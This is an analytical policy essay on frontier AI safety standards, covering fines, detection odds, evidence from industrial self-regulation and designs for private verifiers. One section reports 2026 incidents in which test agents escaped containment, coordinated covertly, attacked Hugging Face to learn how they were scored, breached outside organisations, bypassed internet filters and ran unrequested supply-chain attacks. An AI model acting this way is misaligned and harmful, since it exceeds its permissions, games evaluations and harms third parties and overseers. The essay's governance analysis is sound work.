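Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer can be fined for ignoring a formal request for information or giving incomplete or misleading answers, even if its model is safe. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties. A company that answered the AI Office the way OpenAI allegedly answered California would risk a much larger penalty than under SB 53.

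Outsiders have little basis for scoring compliance with the Code of Practice. A study like the one by Wang and colleagues could count the published summaries, but only the AI Office could tell whether the unredacted reports contain the analysis the Code requires. The office's evaluation unit is so small that it may have to choose which reports to examine closely.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

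The AI Act allows much larger fines than SB 53. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The AI Act's maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which comes to $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

A company deciding whether to cut a corner would also consider how likely it is to be caught. A simple estimate of the expected fine multiplies the fine by the chance of having to pay it:

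| Chance of paying the maximum fine | SB 53, one violation | SB 53, 20 violations | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $200,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $2 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $10 million | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $20 million | $600 million |

Suppose the developer can save $10 million by skipping a month of testing. The maximum fine under SB 53 for one violation would not deter it even if detection were certain. If it faced the maximum fine for 20 violations, a 50 per cent chance of detection would make the expected fine equal to the saving. Under the AI Act, a chance of less than 2 per cent would be enough.

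The number of violations therefore matters in California, and nobody yet knows how courts will count them. If a developer skips a promised test on each of five models, that could be five violations. If it hides an incident for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100. Nolan writes that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts.

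The same uncertainty affects the suit against OpenAI. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted a million customers who had each received a misleading statement, each would owe $2.5 billion.

European fines may also deter less than the table suggests, because the AI Office will rarely impose the maximum. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the skipped month of testing and a 50 per cent chance of then proving its case, and that it fines the developer a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × $60 million, or $6 million, which is less than the developer would save by skipping the tests.

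Detection is much likelier for some duties than for others. The estimates below are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Duty | How a breach might come to light | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or a report on a model | Anyone can look for the document | High |
| Report an incident that harms an outsider | The victim complains, or researchers find traces of it | Moderate |
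| Report an incident inside the company | An employee speaks out | Low |
| Carry out the tests in the framework | A watchdog compares the published results with the promise | Low to moderate |
| Protect model weights | An auditor looks, or a theft becomes known | Low |

A company that responded only to expected fines would publish its documents on time and spend less on security and internal monitoring. The White House scores somewhat fit this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, while 11 showed no evidence of protecting model weights. But those promises carried no fines, and some of the 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

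Independent audits would raise the chance of detection in the lower rows of the table. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Audits alone would not have removed the financial incentive to skip a test. If they had raised the chance of detecting a skipped test from 5 to 50 per cent, the expected fine for one violation would have risen from $50,000 to $500,000, still a small fraction of the $10 million saved.

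The AI Office can also order a model off the market, which could cost the developer far more than a fine. If the developer earned a quarter of its $20 billion in Europe and all of those sales depended on the model, a withdrawal would cost it about $96 million a week. After seven weeks it would have lost more than the largest possible fine. In California's suit, a court order to change its testing could likewise cost OpenAI more than penalties would. A developer may also fear losing customers, or researchers who joined because they believed its safety promises.

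## Whether the standards reduce harm

Full compliance with a standard may not make anyone safer. A standard's effectiveness is the reduction in harm or risk that it causes, and measuring this requires an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Nobody has yet done this for frontier AI. Researchers have done it for chemical plants, workplaces and environmental auditors, where there are hundreds or thousands of sites to compare and the harm is common enough to count.

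### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes were management-based, so each company set its own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

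Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 worked much the same way.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were in the programme. The researchers took each plant's emissions from the reports it had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared the total with the total expected for a plant of that size and line of business, and compared members with non-members on that basis.

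Companies that polluted more than was typical for their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this method relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. They were fairly confident that membership had not sped up improvement, but less confident that it had slowed it.

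The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution by non-members, which makes its members look worse by comparison.

A study of accidents had much more favourable results. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 per cent of the same baseline.

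Companies under heavy regulatory pressure over pollution were more likely to join, and the larger estimate depends on the assumption that this pressure had no effect of its own on accidents. But a company under such pressure might also replace old valves, which would prevent accidents whether or not it joined. Matching avoids that assumption but can miss differences between companies that the data do not record.

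The findings on emissions and accidents can both be true. An explosion destroys the owner's plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A voluntary code may work better where companies already have a strong interest in doing what it recommends.

The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they are evidence against the idea that any outside check is enough. A certifier may confirm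 that a company has a safety management system without finding out whether its valves leak.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit members' plants and judge how well the operators run them. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

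Rees thought INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Rees's conclusion comes from a close study of one institution, and there is no good way to quantify INPO's effect. Every American nuclear operator belonged, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. If the plants became safer, those rules and the operators' growing experience deserve some of the credit.

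### Laws that require a plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made manufacturers review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants subject to these laws with other plants, using a sample of just over 31,000 plants. Those under the laws had larger reductions in total pounds of toxic releases. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

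This is good evidence that a rule can work without specifying which measures companies must take or what results they must achieve. Responsible Care also let companies set their own targets, but its members chose to join, while the state laws covered even companies that would rather have stayed out. That may explain why the results differ, though the two studies also measured pollution differently.

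Part of the apparent improvement may come from how plants reported. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project behind Bennear's paper, describes a related study of Massachusetts, where plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. Up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline in releases may have come from plants dropping below that threshold and no longer having to report.

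Suppose a plant must report its releases of a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. It uses 10,100 pounds and releases 3,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its reported releases fall to zero, although its real releases hardly change. Plants in states without planning laws faced similar federal thresholds, so this bias would inflate Bennear's estimate only if the laws made plants more likely to fall below the thresholds.

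### Inspectors and auditors

Some of the best evidence about enforcement comes from California, where the state's workplace safety inspectors chose some sites at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages or sales. Both groups had to obey the same rules, so the difference measures the effect of the inspections.

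*The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants' air emissions fell by 15 per cent on average after an inspection. Inspectors may choose plants that already pollute heavily, which weakens the evidence, so Hanna and Oliva compared each plant's emissions before and after its own inspections rather than comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (under $500) for an audit, less than proper readings would have cost most of them, and some auditors were apparently making up numbers.

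Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
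3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to retake a random 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how accurate those visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by 80 per cent, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between readings). The dirtiest plants cut pollution most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

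Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from getting rid of dishonest auditors. But the researchers introduced all four changes together and could not tell how much each one contributed. An official who copied only the random assignment might see a much smaller improvement.

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. These rules achieved little while plants chose their auditors and hardly anybody retook the readings.

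### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety rules for aircraft, but it had long authorised some of Boeing's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

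Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. Those officials did not know about the software's expanded role, and the manuals and training did not cover it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

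The 737 MAX crashes are a serious warning about delegation, but they don't show how much risk it adds. The FAA had certified other airliners in a similar way, and American commercial aviation was extremely safe in the decade before the crashes. As the argument from dispersed knowledge would predict, Boeing's engineers knew far more about the software than the FAA did, and officials needed someone with that knowledge to share it.

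### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

| Evidence | What differed between the groups | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox; Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Some companies joined an industry code and others did not | An industry-written code on top of existing law |
| Li and colleagues; the study of certification and emissions | Members had to obtain outside certification from 2005 | Checking |
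| Bennear | Some states required plants to write a plan | A public, management-based rule |
| Levine and colleagues; Hanna and Oliva | Inspectors visited some sites, or visited at different times | Enforcement |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone retook the readings | Enforcement |
| INPO; Boeing 737 MAX | No comparison group | Neither, though both suggest how supervision can succeed or fail |

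None of these studies compares a standard written by industry with one written by a regulator for the same danger. The research on Responsible Care comes closest, but before 2005 the programme had neither outside checks nor real penalties. Its poor results on emissions could come from the wording of the codes, the lack of enforcement, or both.

A fair test would give half the companies an industry's code and the other half a regulator's, with the same inspectors and penalties for both. When people cite these studies in favour of government-written rules, the evidence often supports government inspection instead, and inspectors could enforce an industry-written code just as well.

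### AI agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using about 1,200 AI agents that it believed were isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

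The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The break-ins began in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

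These incidents caused far less harm than the mass deaths that most AI safety standards are meant to prevent. They are still useful evidence, because the same weakness could do much more damage with a more capable model or a target such as a hospital.

### Which requirements covered the failure

| Standard | Did it cover a model that escapes from a test? | What is publicly known about compliance |
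|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Barely; they promised testing, not safe testing | The companies were testing their models, as they had promised |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | In general terms, through the promise to assess and reduce risks | Each company decides what is sufficient, so a breach is hard to prove |
| OpenAI's framework | It required safeguards during development only at the "critical" level | OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September |
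| EU Code of Practice | Partly; it covers loss of control and models that try to copy themselves out | The detailed reports go only to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Partly; frameworks must address internal use, and developers must report critical incidents | Incident reports are confidential |

The legal disputes over these incidents depend mostly on older laws and have not settled whether anyone broke an AI safety standard. Judging by the public record, a developer could have followed most of these standards and still had its agents attack another company.

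Several standards also encourage the kind of test that went wrong. To test hacking ability as thoroughly as the European Code requires, an evaluator may have to turn off the model's filters, give it good tools and tell it to break into a computer system. A more thorough test is therefore more dangerous if the model escapes the test environment.

A standard copied from several developers' practice keeps any gaps they share. For example, none of the nine elements in METR's comparison of company frameworks was about keeping a model contained during a test. A standard written from those elements would have left containment out, even if it had included elements that only one company had. Some companies may have had internal rules on containment that METR did not count.

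Public drafters also had little success here. The European Code's section on models that copy themselves out mainly covers protecting model weights. A developer that followed it carefully might have built some of the barriers that would have stopped the agents, but the Code does not treat attacks on other organisations during testing as a separate problem. Biologists have long worked under rules that treat research on dangerous germs as a hazard in itself. A regulator who borrowed from those rules could have seen the gap in AI testing before any incident.

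OpenAI has since tightened its procedures, so a drafter surveying the industry now would find containment practices that it lacked in 2025. Drafters can add such a lesson to a standard codified from industry practice quite quickly, but only after at least one company has learned it.

### The pauses and what followed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

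No regulator is known to have ordered these pauses. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, but it still stopped some of its work. Public embarrassment and fear of another incident may have done more to cause the pauses than any written commitment. But such pauses come after the failure, and a company can end them whenever it chooses.

After OpenAI had restarted, another agent in a training run got past a filter on internet lookups on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.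 OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding back a finished model probably cost the company a lot of money, so the decision is better evidence that its internal reviews matter than a published policy would be.

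It is hard to say whether the August controls helped. The September escape shows they were incomplete, but it was much less serious than an attack by 700 agents. Without the controls, OpenAI might have had several more escapes or no additional ones. To estimate the effect, an outsider would need to know how many agents OpenAI ran before and after the controls were introduced, and how often those agents tried to escape in each period.

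Models may also be getting harder to control. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Better containment could therefore have reduced the risk from any given model while the total risk rose.

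### Why there is no estimate for AI

Counting incidents before and after a law takes effect would be the obvious way to measure its effect, but it could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose a law halves the rate at which agents escape and also makes developers look for escapes and disclose them. Over the same year, developers triple the number of agents they run:

| | Year before the law | Year after |
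|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Escapes per million runs | 20 | 10 |
| Actual escapes | 20 | 30 |
| Share found and disclosed | 25% | 60% |
| Escapes the public hears about | 5 | 18 |

The law worked in that it made each run half as dangerous, but the public would hear about more than three times as many escapes and might conclude that the law had failed. A weak law that gave developers a reason to stop looking for escapes could appear to have succeeded.

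There are also very few companies to study, so even a large effect could be hard to detect. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and a rule halves this to 5 per cent. There would still be about a 48 per cent chance that a year with the rule had at least as many incidents as a year without it. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9 per cent fall in injuries because they had 818 workplaces and injuries are common.

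There is also no good comparison group. Bennear could compare plants in different states because each plant is in one place. A frontier developer normally trains one model for everybody, so when California requires a precaution, users in Texas get it too. The laws also overlap. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the EU's enforcement powers in August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while companies were already changing their own practices. If escapes became rarer in 2027, all of these might have contributed, and so might a change in how developers train their models.

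It is even harder to tell whether a standard prevents catastrophes, because the absence of one could mean that the standard worked or that it was unnecessary. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted the same difficulty in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. They suggested that regulators track near misses and other warning signs with the industry's help, but cautioned that such data may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as enforceable targets.

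A regulator could get a better measure by running the same containment test on every developer's systems twice a year, with the developer's normal safeguards switched on. The results would not depend on what companies chose to report. They could show whether containment had improved, but would not prove that a particular law had caused the improvement.

### How far the industrial results carry over

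Responsible Care is a reasonable guide to voluntary AI promises that nobody checks. It suggests that companies with poor records will join as readily as those with good ones, and that membership alone will not make them improve faster. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so journalists and campaigners can watch each one more closely. But King and Lenox could measure emissions because the law required every large plant to report them, and outsiders have no comparable figures for AI.

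INPO resembles the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because both have few members and an accident at one member can damage all of them. But INPO's members competed much less than the AI companies do, and they knew that a public regulator could shut down a plant. The planned AI body would reportedly begin with no public supervisor. INPO's reputation is therefore a poor argument for that version of the plan, though a better one for the supervised body that Hassabis first proposed.

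Bennear's findings give some support to other management-based laws, such as SB 53. According to the EPA report, such rules are likely to be most cost-effective where companies differ widely, the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, and the regulator would need too much information to use conventional rules. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI. The size of the effect Bennear found is a poor guide for AI, since a factory saves money by using less solvent and its owner can see the result in a month. But the problem with reporting thresholds does apply to AI. A developer could keep a training run just under 10²⁶ operations and so keep an almost equally capable model out of the official figures.

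Inspections would probably reduce harm at AI companies, as they did in California, because companies should take more care when someone may visit. But the 9 per cent figure would be meaningless for AI. An inspector in a factory can see a missing guard on a saw, and the rules specify what the guard should look like. An inspector at an AI company would have to know how a test environment connects to the internet, and there is no agreed list yet of what to look for.

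The Gujarat result is the most directly useful because the same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in 2026 has this weakness. Checking the auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution, though. An independent agency can sample the same chimney again a few weeks later and compare the numbers. But two competent evaluators can test the same model for hacking ability and get different scores because one had better tools, so a gap between their results would not prove that either was dishonest.

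The Boeing case applies most closely to regulators who rely on a developer's staff to tell them what a model can do. Boeing's software became more powerful during development, but the officials responsible for pilot training kept using the old description. A developer can change a model just as significantly without retraining it, by giving it new tools or more time to work on its own. An official who had approved the original safety report would need to know about such a change before customers began using the changed model.

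## Public requirements with private verifiers

A legislature can decide how much danger the public should accept without knowing how to test a model for that danger. In several designs, a public body sets the result that developers must reach, and private bodies turn it into tests and check whether developers pass.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first circulated a design of this kind in 2019. Their 2026 paper *Regulatory Markets* starts from two problems. The first is a "technical deficit": legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. Governments usually respond by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which creates the second problem, a "democratic deficit", because private committees then settle questions about values.

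They accept that engineers can safely settle some questions. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for riverboat boilers, and everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People disagree much more about what counts as discrimination by an AI system, and courts and legislatures normally settle such disputes. Catastrophic risk falls in between, because nobody wants a mass-casualty attack but people can reasonably disagree about how much extra risk to accept in return for a useful model.

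In their view, industry standards have not closed the technical gap either. ISO's management standard for AI requires a company to set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but the company chooses the objectives and how to measure them.

Under a regulatory market, the work would proceed in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as the rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
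2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

A private regulator could write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations, much as an agency does. Hadfield and Clark also expect it to invest in better tools. For example, a bank regulator might build software that continually samples transactions. Competition between regulators would reward those that reach the public target at the lowest cost. FINRA faces no such competition, because American brokerages generally have to join it.

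Clark works for one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate. The argument may still be right, but Clark's employment there is a reason to scrutinize the developer's power to choose its own regulator.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, apply the idea to frontier developers. They call the private bodies independent verification organisations, a name California has also adopted. The verifiers would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or let its methods go out of date. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the group that sponsored California's bill on verifiers, so he is an advocate for the model as well as an expert on it.

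### A voluntary version

Dean Ball, then also a fellow at Fathom, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, and a developer that opted in would have to satisfy one of them that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer under tort law, the law on compensation for injuries.

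Ball would certify whole companies, because models change almost weekly and a threshold set for today's frontier models soon covers much smaller firms. Certification could then cover models a company uses only internally. The private bodies could also pass safety information between developers that fear antitrust trouble from sharing it directly.

Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 billion claim after criminals use its model against hospitals. A certificate that protects it from that claim is worth about $50 million a year. The developer therefore has a strong reason to seek one, and a reason to prefer the least demanding body that can issue it. If the attack happened anyway, the hospitals could not claim against the developer. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and a certificate that required better care would make an attack less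 likely. Whether the public gains depends on how much the certificate reduces that risk.

The bargain would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was not misuse by a customer.

### What California has enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 was originally close to Ball's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions. In the original, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Developers of certified models would have received a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care: a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. In a later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, a state commission would have written minimum standards for compliance and "advanced" standards for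 safety.

Legislators removed the presumption, the commission and its two sets of standards before passing the bill. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how verifiers apply for designation, what qualifies them, and when to suspend them. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

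SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case. California now has a procedure for approving verifiers, but the law sets no level of safety for a model to reach. Until California sets one, a verifier that assesses risk will have to judge for itself how much is too much, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark wanted to fix.

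*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) covers auditors who check whether a company's controls meet state law. It requires a state agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. An auditor may not assess its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement. It must tell the developer, but not the public, about any gaps in the evidence it saw. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation.

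Registration under AB 1405 is a weaker check than designation under SB 813, because auditors register by supplying information about themselves and their procedures and do not have to pass a test of skill. AB 1405 also directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Audits therefore rely partly on codified industry practice, even though a public authority wrote the law.

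Legislators also weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still requires people who leave a developer to wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for.

### What California's experts recommend

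On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both laws and to have experts recommend changes within two months. Hadfield was one of the four experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists placing verifiers inside the laboratories among the ideas under consideration.

The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It recommends that the state rather than companies set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

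The news outlet CalMatters describes several further recommendations:

- The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- It would consider assigning verifiers to developers itself.
- A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

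These recommendations would supply most of what SB 813 lacks, but they have no force unless the legislature adopts them. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, which are easier to write into law than a working system of verifiers. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse a particular plan.

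### A blueprint for federal law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, would leave much more of the work to government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each would publish a framework addressing five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control.

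A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, but not simply adopt what most companies do. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone. New standards could change the technical details but not reduce the public's margin of safety.

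ARI distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework ("compliance assurance") from judging whether the framework is good enough ("adequacy assurance"). Verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but ARI would never delegate the judgement of adequacy. The audits promised in the White House accord cover only compliance.

Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough competent private verifiers appeared in an area of risk, each developer would also choose one to work alongside the government examiners. In the last phase, each developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while federal examiners would permanently keep a share of the checking.

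| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the test | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | The government | Licensed private regulators | The developer | The government | It meets a legal duty |
| Ball | Private bodies, within limits the government sets | The same private bodies | Presumably developers that opt in | The government, as overseer | Protection from suits over customers' misuse |
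| SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody yet | Each verifier proposes its own methods | The developer, at market rates | The Government Operations Agency | Evidence that a court may consider |
| California's November report (recommended) | The state | Probably licensed verifiers | The developer, plus a surcharge | The state | It would meet a legal duty |
| ARI (proposed) | A federal regulator | Federal examiners, later with verifiers under supervision | Developers pay verifiers through a public fund | The federal regulator | No immunity, but compliance would satisfy equivalent state duties |

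### When verifiers compete for customers

Competition among verifiers improves verification when the developers who hire them want it to be rigorous. But a developer that wants to release its model next month may prefer a verifier that asks few questions. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent lax verification by auditing verifiers against the public target.

For bank fraud, the government should be able to judge private verifiers by outcomes. If a bank handles a million transactions a year and 2,000 fraudulent ones get through where the target allows 1,000, the government can see that the bank's verifier is failing. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, so the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods or repeat some of their tests.

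The threat of losing a licence is also weaker for a verifier that depends on one client. Suppose each client brings in $2 million of profit a year, and one of them threatens to leave unless the verifier passes an unsafe model. The government repeats a fifth of all examinations and revokes the licence of any verifier it catches:

| | Verifier with one client | Verifier with ten clients |
|---|---|---|
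| Yearly profit at stake if it loses its licence | $2 million | $20 million |
| Cost of refusing to pass the model | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected cost of passing it | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Pass the model | Refuse |

ARI would therefore cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. There are so few developers, however, that a cap could leave little competition among verifiers. Under a cap of 20 per cent, a verifier needs at least five clients, so if ten developers each hire one verifier, the market has room for only two verifiers. The cap would be less restrictive if verifiers also worked for other industries, and ARI would adjust it to the size of the market.

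A government could also test the verifiers directly by giving each the same model with a known dangerous skill and seeing which ones find the skill. This would not require waiting for an accident. But officials would have to build such models, keep the details secret, and guard the models as carefully as any other dangerous model.

### Choosing and paying the verifier

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The developer cannot offer a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a different verifier the next year. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so the laboratories will keep working with them.

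Free help from a company can make a verifier dependent on it. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free access to its models for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR still published unflattering findings, so there is no sign that the arrangement softened its report. But an investigator with less money might have been unable to do the work without the company's help, and a company could refuse that help next time.

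The proposed remedies all have costs:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns the verifier | Shopping for a lenient one | Officials must match skills to models, and verifiers have less reason to cut prices or improve |
| Developers pay into a public fund | Direct pressure over fees | Administration, and a new target for political interference |
| A second verifier | Reliance on one opinion | Twice the fees and staff, and one more organisation holding secrets |
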